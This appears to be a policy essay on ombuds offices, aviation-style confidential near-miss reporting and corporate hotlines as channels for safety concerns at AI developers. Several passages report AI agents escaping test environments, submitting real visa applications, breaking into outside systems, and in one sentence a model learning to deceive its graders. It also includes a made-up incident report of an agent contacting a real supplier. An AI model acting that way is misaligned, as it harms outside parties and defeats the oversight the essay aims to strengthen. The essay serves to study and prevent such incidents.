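If every conversation with an ombuds put the company on notice, any of them could start an inquiry that the visitor had no way to stop, and people with half-formed worries would stay away. A sceptic could call the lack of notice a convenient way for executives to hear about trouble without legally knowing of it. The American Bar Association does list, among the benefits of its model law, that organisations could be confident they would not be liable for communications with the ombuds. But the visitor can put the company on notice whenever she likes, by making a formal report or by asking the ombuds to pass on her concern officially. The ombuds should remind her before she leaves that she hasn't done so yet, because people tend to forget what they heard at the start of a difficult conversation.

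### Can a court make an ombuds talk?

The two best-known American decisions on this question conflict, although both involve the same company, the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas, and the same ombuds, Therese Clemente.

In *Kientzy v. McDonnell Douglas Corp* (1991), a security officer named Mary Kientzy said the company had dismissed her because she was a woman. She had gone to Clemente after a disciplinary committee decided against her, and she believed that a member of the committee, who had since died, had also spoken to Clemente. Her lawyers wanted to question Clemente under oath. A federal magistrate judge in Missouri refused, after applying a four-part test:

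1. The people talking believed that nobody would disclose what they said.
2. The relationship depends on confidentiality.
3. Society has reason to encourage that relationship.
4. Disclosure would harm the relationship more than it would help to decide the case correctly.

The judge thought that forcing Clemente to testify would destroy the office's reputation for confidentiality. Kientzy's lawyers could still ask other witnesses what they knew about her dismissal, but not what they had told Clemente.

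Six years later, in *Carman v. McDonnell Douglas Corporation* (1997), a federal appeals court reached the opposite conclusion. Frank Carman, a manager who had been laid off, was suing for age discrimination and wanted Clemente's notes. The company argued that no employee would feel comfortable confiding in an ombuds whom a court could later order to disclose the conversation. The judges thought an employee would worry much more that the ombuds was biased towards the company and would "tell management everything that the employee says". An ombuds could still promise not to tell management, whatever the courts decided. The company had also offered no evidence that ombuds resolved disputes better than other methods did.

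*Carman* carries more weight because it comes from a higher court, whose rulings bind the judge who decided *Kientzy*. The International Ombuds Association plays down the ruling, saying that McDonnell Douglas had closed the programme and did not defend it vigorously. The company did have little evidence, but the opinion doesn't mention a closure, and the judges considered the company's main argument at some length before rejecting it.

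Most employees at an AI developer probably worry much more about their manager than about a lawsuit. But a lawsuit did reveal Ilya Sutskever's memo about Sam Altman, and another could reveal an ombuds's notes unless the ombuds had already destroyed them.

The law is also unsettled in California, where many AI developers are based and where the *Carman* ruling doesn't bind courts. In 1995, a state appeals court gave some protection to mediation sessions run by an ombuds, relying on the right to privacy in California's constitution. A 2017 ruling made it harder to claim that protection by requiring the person who wants secrecy to justify it. The IOA warns that an ombuds in California can't assume a court will keep their conversations private.

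The American Bar Association's model law would prevent courts in any state that adopted it from compelling an ombuds to disclose what visitors said. The association endorsed the text in February 2026. By June it had formed a group with the International Ombuds Association (IOA) to work out the next steps, according to Ombuds Blog's *IOA and ABA Form Joint Taskforce for Ombuds Model Act* (2026). Until a state adopts the model law, an ombuds there who promises a visitor confidentiality and then defies a court order to disclose the conversation risks punishment for contempt.

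### How good is the evidence that ombuds offices work?

Clemente's office received about 4,800 communications between 1985 and January 1991, or roughly 800 to 1,000 a year. The magistrate judge who reported the figure didn't say how many employees the office served, how many of them used it or what they talked about. The appeals judges in *Carman* complained that they had no context for judging the number. According to the *Kientzy* opinion, the office had never persuaded the company to reverse a disciplinary committee's decision. The office had no authority to reverse those decisions itself, and it may have settled many smaller disputes that no court would hear of.

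Counts of visits nearly always come from ombuds offices themselves, since nobody else is allowed to know who came. For example, the two people who provide the IOA's ombuds service for its own members also write the service's annual report (Smythe and Smith (2025), in *IOA Ombuds Annual Report 2025*). Much of the case for ombuds also comes from the profession. A subcommittee of the American Bar Association's ombuds committee drafted the model law with the IOA's help. The subcommittee argues in its report that ombuds build trust and resolve conflicts early, but the report doesn't include measurements of either effect.

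The profession may be right that ombuds offices help, but its own rules make this hard to check. If an ombuds destroys his notes, researchers can't return a year later to ask whether the visitors' problems went away. Counting visits doesn't help much, because the count doesn't show what visitors would have done without the office. Suppose 60 people use a new office in its first year. If most of them would otherwise have said nothing, the office has brought many hidden problems to light, but it may only have slowed things down if most would have told their manager the same afternoon.

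A better test would be to open the office in half of a company's divisions a year before the others. Researchers could then compare the two groups' staff turnover, formal reports and answers to an anonymous survey about concerns people had kept to themselves, without seeing the ombuds's notes.

Evidence from research institutions is of limited help to an AI developer. The University of California has ombuds offices, and its rules limit their authority to receive notice, keep records or conduct formal investigations. Some US national laboratories also have ombuds offices. Their existence shows that such offices are compatible with scientific work, some of it secret, but not whether scientists use them to discuss dangerous experiments or authorship disputes.

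### Would one suit an AI developer?

No frontier developer seems to have announced an ombuds for its staff. In a 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies who could receive whistleblowers' reports, with "Ombudsperson" as one option. It published three companies' replies to that question, including OpenAI's, and none chose that option. A company with an ombuds might not have chosen it either, since an ombuds doesn't receive reports, but an ombuds nobody knew about would be of little use.

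There also seems to be no detailed public proposal for an ombuds to handle AI safety concerns. The closest is a general suggestion for technology companies by Karen Wickre, a former editorial director at Twitter. She was writing about human resources departments that ignored or punished people who complained of harassment. According to Ombuds Blog's *Tech Strategist Suggests Ombuds as a Fix for 'Broken' HR System* (2017), she proposed an ombuds who might serve a limited term and report directly to the top of the company.

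An ombuds would probably be most useful for disagreements about risk. Suppose the engineer thinks a test is too easy to reveal a dangerous model, and the executive who approved it thinks she is being unreasonable. The ombuds could relay arguments between them, or bring them together with someone both trust to judge the technical question. An ombuds who can't follow the argument could send her to Third Opinion's outside experts. But mediators tend to look for a solution that both sides can accept, and the people whom a dangerous model might hurt don't take part in the mediation. If the engineer and the executive agree to launch now and improve the test later, that would resolve their dispute without making the public any safer.

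An ombuds may break confidentiality if they think there is an imminent risk of serious harm, and this exception is harder to apply at an AI developer than at most companies. If an engineer reports that the public is already using a model nobody has tested for biological risk, the ombuds might decide that the risk is imminent and tell the chief executive, even if the engineer objects. They might equally decide that a missing test is not evidence of such a risk. Either decision takes technical judgement that a trained mediator is unlikely to have.

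Companies can also widen the imminent-risk exception to confidentiality. The IOA notes that some may count a threat to sensitive proprietary information as an imminent risk, and that a national laboratory might include any threat to national security. An AI developer could easily adopt both definitions. An employee who told the ombuds that anyone on her team could copy the model's weights would then have no promise of confidentiality, even though the company needs to hear about such problems. The charter should define the exceptions narrowly, and staff should read them before talking to the ombuds.

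A simpler problem is that, because of secrecy between teams, an employee may not know whether she is allowed to tell the ombuds what she has seen. The company would have to clear the ombuds, in writing, to hear about any project. He could then also help employees with questions about the secrecy rules. Koch and his co-authors report that Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". If staff were unsure what they could share with evaluators, an ombuds could have asked managers to clarify the rules without revealing who wanted to know.

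He would have been less help to Jasmine Wang, another of the three. She says she accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could still reach because of an IT mistake at OpenAI, and reported it within minutes. If she had told an ombuds instead, the company would not have known, and if it had found out later, she would have looked as if she had hidden what happened. An ombuds also could not have overruled the dismissals.

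The company would also pay the ombudsman's salary, and the *Carman* judges expected employees to worry about that. A fixed term, his own budget and the right to hire a lawyer who doesn't work for the company would make him harder to pressure. But staff can't see whether he resists pressure in private. They will judge him mostly by whether colleagues got into trouble after visiting him, and it could take years for him to earn their trust.

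### One office for several developers

Several developers could share an ombuds office instead. The basic arrangement isn't new, since the mediation firm MWI already provides outside ombuds to different clients, including the pharmacy chain CVS Health. But the International Ombuds Association's *Guidance for Dual Role Ombuds* recommends a full-time, dedicated ombuds where possible and treats contract ombuds as an alternative.

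A shared office would depend less on any one company than an in-house ombuds does. If six developers paid equal shares and one withdrew in anger, the office would lose a sixth of its budget, while an in-house ombuds would lose their job if their company withdrew its funding. A shared office could also serve people who have no proper channel now, such as an annotator who doesn't know which developer her task is for or an evaluator who tests models for several developers.

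An ombuds office serving six developers could notice problems that no single company would see. If staff at three of them separately described skipping tests to meet launch dates, the office could warn all six without saying where the reports came from. This would protect the staff's identities very well, but each company could assume the warning was meant for its competitors.

The biggest obstacle is trade secrets. A shared ombuds office would hear about unreleased models from competing companies, and each company would be tempted to tell its staff to say as little as possible. The office could assign a different ombuds to each developer and let them share only general patterns with one another. It would also need a written right of access to each company's chief executive and board, because if executives can ignore the office, it can offer the people who come to it little beyond advice.

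With those terms, a shared office looks better than a company's own for someone who doesn't trust her executives, and for people who aren't on the payroll. An ombuds inside the company is better for quarrels and misunderstandings, because he knows the people and can talk to them the same day. The engineer with the missing test could use either to work out what to do next, but while the public is using the model, she should also report the gap formally and soon.

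## What can AI developers learn from aviation's system for individual reports?

An ombuds can help an engineer who finds that an AI agent reached the internet during a test, but the ombuds destroys his notes, and other developers learn nothing from what she saw. American aviation has worked for 50 years on how to share such lessons while protecting the people who report them. Through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a pilot who makes a mistake can warn every other pilot about it without revealing who she is, and can often avoid a penalty by doing so.

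### What happens to one pilot's report

In December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountaintop. Their airline told its own pilots about the incident, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

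The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a reporting programme. It recognised that its role as a regulator that can fine pilots and suspend their licences "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program" (quoted in AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*). It therefore asked the space agency NASA, which cannot punish pilots, to collect the reports. NASA began collecting them in April 1976.

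Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, describes a report he made in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. Another radio call had drowned out part of a controller's message, so he thought he had permission to enter busy airspace when the controller had told him to stay out. The mistake had no consequences, but another pilot could easily mishear the same words when another aircraft is in the way.

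NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out what happens to a report like his:

1. The reporter fills in a form with her name and contact details on a strip at the top.
2. Two analysts read it within five working days. If it describes a serious hazard, they can send an alert, without names, to whoever is able to fix it.
3. An analyst may telephone her to clear up anything she left vague. NASA calls its newsletter *CALLBACK*.
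4. The analysts delete everything that could identify her or anyone else in the report. They return the strip, stamped with the date, as her proof of filing.
5. NASA destroys the original, adds the most useful reports to a public database and prints extracts in the newsletter.

The FAA says NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality. Staff may call reporters back less often than the process suggests. In an older interview with InvestigateWest, the system's director at the time said that staff fully processed only 20% of reports, and that full processing included contacting the reporter.

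In June 2026, NASA received 11,992 reports, nearly half of them from airline and air taxi pilots, according to its *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026). NASA issued 35 alerts that month. It has received more than 2.3 million reports since 1976.

### The waiver of penalty

Filing a report doesn't stop the FAA from finding out about a mistake some other way, for example from a controller who saw it on radar. If that happens, the FAA can still rule that the pilot broke a regulation. But under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

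- She broke the rule inadvertently and not deliberately.
- The case did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of a rule in the previous five years.
- She can prove that she filed within ten days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

The FAA also promises not to use the report itself as evidence against the person who filed it, unless the report describes a crime or an accident. NASA passes those reports to the authorities with the reporter's name on them, so a pilot who reports a crash gets neither confidentiality nor a waiver of penalties.

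### A recipient that cannot punish

A developer can't copy this feature by itself, because it can always dismiss the person reporting. It can hire an outside firm to take the reports, but that firm still works for the developer.

AI developers could set up a shared reporting office that would not depend on any one company. Business aviation has a similar programme, run by the Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF), which received 1,072 reports from 292 members in the first half of 2025, according to ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025). The developers would still pay for the office together, though, and might prefer it not to publish much.

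A public body would be the closest equivalent to NASA. ARI's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) suggests giving the role to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has expertise in AI, already runs a national database of software flaws, and has no regulatory powers. Money should not be a big obstacle, since NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing about its reporting systems, puts the contract cost of ASRS at about $3 million a year.

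Finding analysts may be harder in AI. NASA employs retired controllers and mechanics and active and retired pilots, but bars them from continuing jobs with airlines or the FAA. Frontier AI has very few retired engineers, and people who recently left a developer may still own its shares.

NASA, which receives the aviation reports, has no power to punish anyone, but it also can't fix the problems reported and can only pass on warnings. In August's newsletter, an air traffic controller describes a near-collision on the approach to Teterboro Airport, near New York, and adds that controllers "have been screaming about this for years". An AI scheme would need a named person at each developer to answer its alerts, or its warnings could go unanswered too.

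### A reward for filing

Unlike pilots, AI engineers have no licence to lose, but they do worry about being punished by their employer. Ordinary promises against retaliation cover only part of that worry, because they protect an employee from punishment for making a report but not for the mistake she reported.

Railways offer a better model than aviation for protecting reporters from discipline by their employers. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for rail staff, and participating railways sign agreements with the rail regulator that protect reporters from both employer discipline and government penalties. An AI developer could make the same promise now, for example by agreeing not to discipline anyone for an inadvertent mistake they report within ten days, provided that nobody was hurt and they had not hidden anything.

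Jasmine Wang says she opened an executive's email by accident and promptly told OpenAI. Under a waiver like the FAA's, her prompt report would have counted in her favour, although OpenAI could still have disputed whether the access was accidental or cited other grounds.

The condition that a mistake must be inadvertent would exclude much of what goes wrong before a launch. An engineer who forgets to disconnect a test from the internet meets the condition, but one who leaves it connected to save an hour before a review does not. Companies need to hear about both cases, but a waiver for deliberate shortcuts would let people break rules and avoid the penalty by reporting themselves. A sensible compromise would be to keep the engineer's name secret in both cases and waive the penalty only for the inadvertent mistake, which is roughly what ASRS does.

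Justin Flores, commenting on Accascina's article, raises a more basic difficulty. Controllers and radar operators can see what a pilot does, so a pilot has good reason to file before someone else reports her. Nobody outside an AI developer can see its tests, so an engineer who makes a mistake in one gains little from a waiver unless the company checks its logs often enough that she expects it to find the mistake.

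### A name that NASA gives back

NASA keeps the reporter's name only long enough to question her, then deletes it. Unlike someone who visits an ombuds, she keeps the dated strip as proof that she raised the problem.

An AI developer would struggle to make the same promise. It owns the email system and the access logs, and if it expects a lawsuit, it may have to keep documents it would otherwise delete. An outside body could make the promise more credibly. If that body were public, it would also need an exemption from freedom of information requests, like the one NASA has for personal details.

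Investigators want developers to preserve more evidence of what their AI agents did. A reporting scheme can keep the agents' logs and still destroy the reporter's name.

### Events instead of culprits

One pilot in the August newsletter strayed half a mile into controlled airspace near Monterey, California, for about a minute. He blamed his loss of awareness and his decision to fly low. He also said he had called the controllers at least four times without an answer. Radio reception on that coast had been bad for years, he wrote, and a transmitter on a nearby ridge would fix it. Someone looking only for a person to blame could have stopped at the pilot's mistakes and never learned about the radio problem or his proposed fix.

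Any developer could copy aviation's approach with a report form that asks what happened, what made it more likely and what stopped it from getting worse, but not who was at fault. This form would not suit a report that an executive knowingly skipped a safety test, because that report has to name the executive, or at least the decision.

### A near-miss report from an AI test

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live government website (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of the applications and said its systems were never compromised.

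Suppose an engineer at another developer has a smaller problem of the same kind. Her report, with made-up names, might read:

> On the night of Tuesday 6 October I ran the purchasing test on Heron 3 for Thursday's launch review. Northgate hosts our test machines. I copied the settings from our August test, which needed internet access, and forgot to turn that access off. At about 2 a.m. the practice copy of a parts catalogue stopped loading. The agent found the real catalogue, which belongs to a supplier in Leeds, and sent the firm four requests for quotes. I saw this in the logs at 8.30, stopped the test and rang the supplier, who deleted the requests. Our checklist covers whether the practice sites work but not whether the machines are offline. My manager approved the settings without opening them because we were two days behind.

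An analyst telephones to ask whether anything would have caught the problem if she hadn't read the logs. Probably not, she says, because the alarm sounds only when the system blocks a connection, and her settings allowed this one. The analyst then writes a version for publication:

> Staff at an AI developer were testing an agent on an office task in an environment they believed was offline. Someone had reused settings from an earlier test that needed internet access. When a practice website stopped loading, the agent found the real website and submitted several forms. Staff noticed hours later, stopped the test and contacted the website's owner, who deleted the forms. The checklist did not cover internet access, and the alarms covered blocked connections but not permitted ones. A reviewer under time pressure had approved the settings without reading them.

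Other developers don't need to know which model it was to act on this. They could:

- try to open an outside website from inside the test environment before every test, and cancel the test if it loads
- make permission to use the internet expire with the test that needed it
- stop the test automatically when a practice site fails
- sound an alarm for any outside connection during an offline test
- search their old logs for the same mistake

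A reporting scheme can't replace a developer's search of its own records, which could turn up a lot. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which a model had reached the open internet. SecurityWeek adds that Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, in a batch of records it had missed.

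When the analyst removed Northgate, readers also lost the useful fact that an outside host was involved. In Anthropic's July incidents, a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). If most developers use outside hosts, the published version could safely mention one, and readers would know to agree with their own host on who checks the connection.

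### Few companies and recognisable events

The engineer's manager would immediately recognise the published version of her report, and he already knows who stopped the test. De-identification protects her from outsiders and from senior people at her company who never heard about that night, but not from her own team, where only a few people could have written the report. A promise not to discipline her would therefore protect her more than secrecy would.

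Outsiders may also guess which company a report concerns. Thousands of pilots could have made a given airspace error, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and their launch dates are public. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes how the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs published an account of its own failures after agents it was testing misbehaved on another organisation's live website. One failure was a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. Trajectory chose to reveal that detail, but an analyst in a confidential scheme would have to write something like "nobody covered for an absent supervisor", which keeps the lesson without the detail that could help identify the company.

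The scheme could also hold a report until it receives a similar one from another company, then publish them together. The delay would not matter much if the report were about a badly designed checklist. For an urgent fault, the scheme could send every developer a private alert before publishing anything.

Having few reports would also make patterns harder to see. If the frontier developers had 20,000 technical staff and one in 50 filed a report each year, the scheme would receive 400 reports annually. NASA issued one alert for roughly every 340 reports in June, so at the same rate the AI scheme would issue about one a year. A larger share of AI reports would probably lead to alerts, because pilots have an incentive to report even tiny errors and AI tests fail in newer ways. But the people running such a small scheme would still have to learn mostly from reading individual reports closely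 rather than from statistics.

### Trade secrets and possible crimes

The engineer's published report contains nothing a competitor could use. The same is true of many near-misses in testing, because they are caused by settings, checklists and tired people. A near-miss from training would be harder to share. If an unusual reward method taught a model to deceive its graders, that method could be a trade secret. The analyst could describe the warning signs and leave out the method, which would help other developers spot the problem but not avoid it.

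Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI already have an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), which found few details of how they use the agreement. But the companies make these exchanges, not individual employees. An engineer who wrote to an outside body could breach her confidentiality agreement, so each developer would have to give its staff written permission.

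Copying the ASRS exception for crimes could also cause problems. If an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, its operators might have committed an offence, even though nobody intended the break-in. Under NASA's rule, the report could then go to prosecutors with the reporting engineer's name on it. An AI scheme would need to specify what happens to reports of unintended break-ins, because staff might otherwise not report the events that other developers most need to hear about.

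### Proposals so far

Incident reporting laws leave out most near-misses. California officials said even the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The EU's code of practice sets deadlines for reporting serious breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that misbehaviour causing neither does not fit cleanly into any of the code's categories. The engineer's four requests for quotes would almost certainly fall outside both the California and EU rules.

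GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near-misses and events during training, testing and internal use. It also wants trials of safe harbours to encourage early, candid reports. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* had already suggested protecting companies from legal liability that arises from taking part in reporting. It also proposed that developers pay a deposit and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. These ideas would give companies a reason to report, and perhaps to stop discouraging their staff from reporting, but they would not protect individual employees from retaliation by their managers.

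The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which an alliance of more than 120 organisations put forward in August 2026, borrows more openly from aviation than any other proposal. Under the draft, members would send SAFE a confidential report within four business days of an incident and an update on repairs within 90 days, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Members would also report certain near-misses, but the draft offers them no safe harbour.

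SAFE resembles ASRS less than its supporters suggest. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes ASRS, which NASA runs, as a system that analyses and responds to flight accidents, but accidents are among the few things ASRS excludes. An Nvidia executive told Axios that ASRS investigators can use data from flight recorders, and compared the recorders to software that records an agent's actions. But ASRS depends on what people choose to write, and NASA does not verify their reports. SAFE's members are mostly organisations, so the engineer's employer would decide whether to report her test. Accascina objects that SAFE also has no neutral public body to fill NASA's role. He proposes "reports confidential, lessons public" as SAFE's default.

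Few proposals would let AI staff file reports themselves. ARI's proposed hub at NIST would take reports from employees about credible dangers. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary hub inspired partly by ASRS. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites ASRS as an example of confidential reporting. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) urges organisations that deploy AI to set up easy-to-use channels for reporting near misses and protected ways to escalate concerns. None has led to a working scheme for staff at frontier developers. The White House's AI task force is designing a process for reporting incidents to federal officials, but Hoefer describes it as one for labs to use.

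No frontier developer seems to have announced a near-miss scheme of its own either, though one could exist without outsiders knowing. OpenAI tells staff who aren't sure whether something counts as misconduct to "tell us anyway", which is good advice but still presents the hotline as a place to report wrongdoing.

An AI developer could start collecting reports internally before there is an outside body to play NASA's role. About 85% of the reports NASA expects to receive through ASRS each year come from airlines, which forward copies of reports their staff have already filed internally. An AI developer could begin with its own short form and a written promise not to punish honest mistakes. Once a suitable outside body exists, the company could forward copies there, so employees would have to describe each incident only once.

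## Do internal channels find problems and get them fixed?

Companies in other industries have run hotlines for decades, so researchers can study whether they work. Most of the evidence is about fraud and harassment, and some of the most detailed figures come from companies that sell hotlines.

### Hotline use and lawsuits

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports made through the hotlines of more than 1,000 listed US companies. The hotline operator NAVEX, which has also run Anthropic's hotline, supplied the data. Companies that received more reports later faced fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits.

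*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the two researchers, gives the size of the effect for an earlier version of the study, which covered more than 900 companies. A company whose hotline use was one standard deviation higher than another's had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, it had 6.9% fewer lawsuits and paid 20.4% less. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average company and one that used its hotline more than five-sixths of the others did.

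The hotlines may not have caused these differences. More profitable companies used their hotlines more, while companies with weaker governance, or with accounts that suggested managers were manipulating earnings, used them less. An honest, competent management team would probably both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits. The researchers controlled for some differences between companies, but honesty is hard to measure. A company that expects to be sued may also discourage hotline reports, because they create records that a court can demand.

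An opposite bias would make busy hotlines look harmful, because a company with more wrongdoing should have more reports and more lawsuits. They looked helpful anyway, so the true benefit could be larger than the study suggests. A hotline operator could test this by promoting the service heavily in randomly chosen divisions of its clients and comparing later outcomes there with those in the other divisions.

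Only 0.7% of the reports were about accounting, although Congress required listed companies to have these channels for accounting complaints. About 55% concerned human resources matters such as harassment and discrimination. Model safety will probably also make up a small share of the reports an AI developer's hotline receives.

### What hotline operators record

The newest large set of figures is in NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026). It covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025:

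| Measure | Median organisation |
|---|---|
| Reports per 100 employees | 1.65 |
| Share of reports that were anonymous | 55% |
| Share of allegations substantiated | 44% |
| Share of named reports substantiated | 50% |
| Share of anonymous reports substantiated | About a third |
| Time to close a case | 28 days |

NAVEX sells hotlines and case-management software, so it benefits if companies think that a high volume of reports is healthy and that anonymous reports are worth having. Its figures also come from its own customers. Safecall (2026), another hotline operator, found a similar share of anonymous reports (56%).

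Small companies should be especially careful with the first figure, because NAVEX leaves out any organisation that received fewer than ten reports in the year. One with 500 employees therefore appears only if it received at least two reports per 100 employees. The figure also depends on which reports an organisation counts. The median was 1.06 per 100 among organisations that recorded only hotline and web reports, and 2.36 among those that also recorded concerns raised in person or by email.

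A report counts as substantiated if an investigation finds it at least partly correct. NAVEX leaves cases closed for lack of information out of its substantiation rate, which probably inflates the rate for anonymous reports. If a company receives 100 anonymous reports, closes 30 for lack of information and confirms 24 of the other 70, its substantiation rate is 34%, although it confirmed only 24% of the reports it received.

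The lower rate for anonymous reports doesn't prove that they are less truthful. Investigators often can't question the sender, and only 31% of anonymous reporters in the median organisation returned to the system to follow up. Directors may also put less effort into these cases. In an experiment described by strategy+business, directors read a hypothetical complaint about fraudulent accounts that was either anonymous or signed. On average, they would have spent about $24,000 investigating the anonymous version and $40,000 on the signed one. The University of New Hampshire's *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (2010) describes the same tendency among audit committee members, especially when an allegation threatened their own reputations.

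Companies substantiated 16% of retaliation complaints, compared with 74% of reports about misused or stolen assets. Some employees may blame an ordinary bad review on a report they made, but it is also much easier to prove that a laptop is missing than to prove why a manager left someone out of a meeting.

### How many workers report, and what happens to them

The Institute of Business Ethics (2024) surveyed more than 12,000 workers in 16 countries. A quarter had been aware of misconduct at work in the previous year, and 64% of those had spoken up. Among those who hadn't, fear for their jobs and the expectation that the company would do nothing were again equally common reasons, at 34% each.

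At those rates, 160 people in a company of 1,000 would speak up each year, while the median company in NAVEX's data would record about 17 reports. The two sources cover different workplaces, and several people may mention the same incident. But the gap still suggests that most concerns never enter a company's records, probably because people raise them with a manager, so hotline statistics describe only a small part of how a company hears about problems.

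Estimates of retaliation vary widely. In the British part of the survey, 29% of those who had raised concerns said they had suffered personal disadvantage or retaliation, according to Portfolio Adviser's *Employees ‘fear retaliation’ as workplace bullying and sexual harassment goes unreported*. Only 753 British workers took part, so if they saw misconduct at the international rate, the 29% is based on about 120 people.

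The accounting firm EY found a lower figure in a global survey, but it asked a different question. 16% of employees said they had faced retaliation or seen it happen to someone else. Four in ten board members said the same, perhaps because they hear about more cases.

The British figure includes people who suffered no harm, unlike figures drawn from lawsuits. It still relies on people's own judgement of why something bad happened to them, and it leaves out anyone who hasn't yet noticed that they were passed over.

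### Who detects corporate fraud

*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 frauds, based on a survey of members who investigated them. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, and internal audit came next with 15%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so they were the source in roughly a quarter of all cases. Customers and vendors supplied many of the other tips, which is a reason to open a channel to people who aren't employees.

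The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) found that organisations with a hotline or other formal reporting mechanism had a median fraud loss of $100,000 and took 11 months to detect the fraud, compared with $150,000 and 17 months for those without one. But all 18 anti-fraud controls that ACFE examined were associated with smaller losses and faster detection. A code of conduct was among the four with the largest reductions, and it seems unlikely that a code alone would prevent so much fraud. Well-run companies tend to have most of these controls, so it is hard to tell how much the hotline contributed.

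Earlier research by the economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales also found that employees detected and reported corporate misconduct more often than auditors, analysts or the media did. However, strategy+business cites a finding that the share of frauds detected by whistleblowers fell from 21% to 16% after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required anonymous channels. The new channels may have achieved little, or companies may have used them to stop some frauds before they grew into cases that researchers would count.

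### Testing whether hotlines answer

In *Paper Versus Practice*, Soltes (2020) tested hotlines at nearly 250 companies. He sent them four made-up inquiries, about accounting manipulation, bribery, harassment and discrimination, and asked what to do. A fifth of the companies had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line, an email address that bounced or a link to the wrong website. About 10% did not reply promptly.

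Most companies did answer, which suggests that hotlines in general are not just for show. But a company can answer a report without investigating it properly. *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, quotes an audit manager at the security company ADT, whose hotline received more than 100 fraud allegations a year. Before 2014, he wrote, nobody adequately investigated them. More than seven calls over two years had pointed to a single theft scheme, which cost the company over $100,000. Acting on the first call might have kept the loss to $7,000.

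### Boeing's 737 MAX

Even a warning that reaches engineers who understand it can fail to prevent an accident. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a single faulty sensor triggered MCAS, a flight-control system that repeatedly pushed the nose down.

Six years before the first crash, Boeing had evidence that MCAS could be dangerous. During early development in 2012, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and concluded that this could be "catastrophic". On 1 November that year, one employee wrote to another that "the reaction time was long", as Fortune (2020) reported.

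The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames the crashes partly on faulty assumptions about how pilots would respond, which the test had called into question. It also finds that the chief project engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it. According to AirInsight's (2020) summary of the committee's findings, concerns raised inside Boeing about MCAS were either inadequately addressed or dismissed. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report. Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the rules.

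The warning got through intake, since the pilot recognised the danger and at least two employees discussed it. It failed during inquiry and escalation because nobody with enough authority made sure that the aircraft would be safe if an ordinary pilot reacted as slowly as the test pilot had. Boeing already had the information, though a hotline might have given a worried engineer another way to press the point. It would have been more useful to require that any test result described as catastrophic go to someone outside the programme, who must approve the response in writing.

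The importance of this test result is easier to see in hindsight, because a new aircraft produces many worrying results and investigators already knew which one mattered. Boeing also redesigned MCAS after 2012, so the version tested was not quite the one on the planes that later crashed.

After the crashes, Boeing introduced a company-wide safety management system. An expert panel ordered by Congress then spent a year reviewing the company's safety culture, using seven surveys and more than 250 interviews. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, completed in 2024, found that staff still doubted that the reporting systems would ensure open communication and protect them from retaliation. Boeing had reorganised the unit whose members do certification work on the FAA's behalf, which made it harder to punish them. But the panel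 found that managers could still punish them through pay and the rankings that decide who is furloughed.

Boeing had asked staff to "Seek, Speak & Listen", but the panel saw little or no attention to seeking or listening, according to The Air Current. Boeing also gave the panel no quantifiable measures of how well its safety initiatives worked, so the panel concluded that the company was not actively monitoring their performance.

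### What carries over to AI safety concerns

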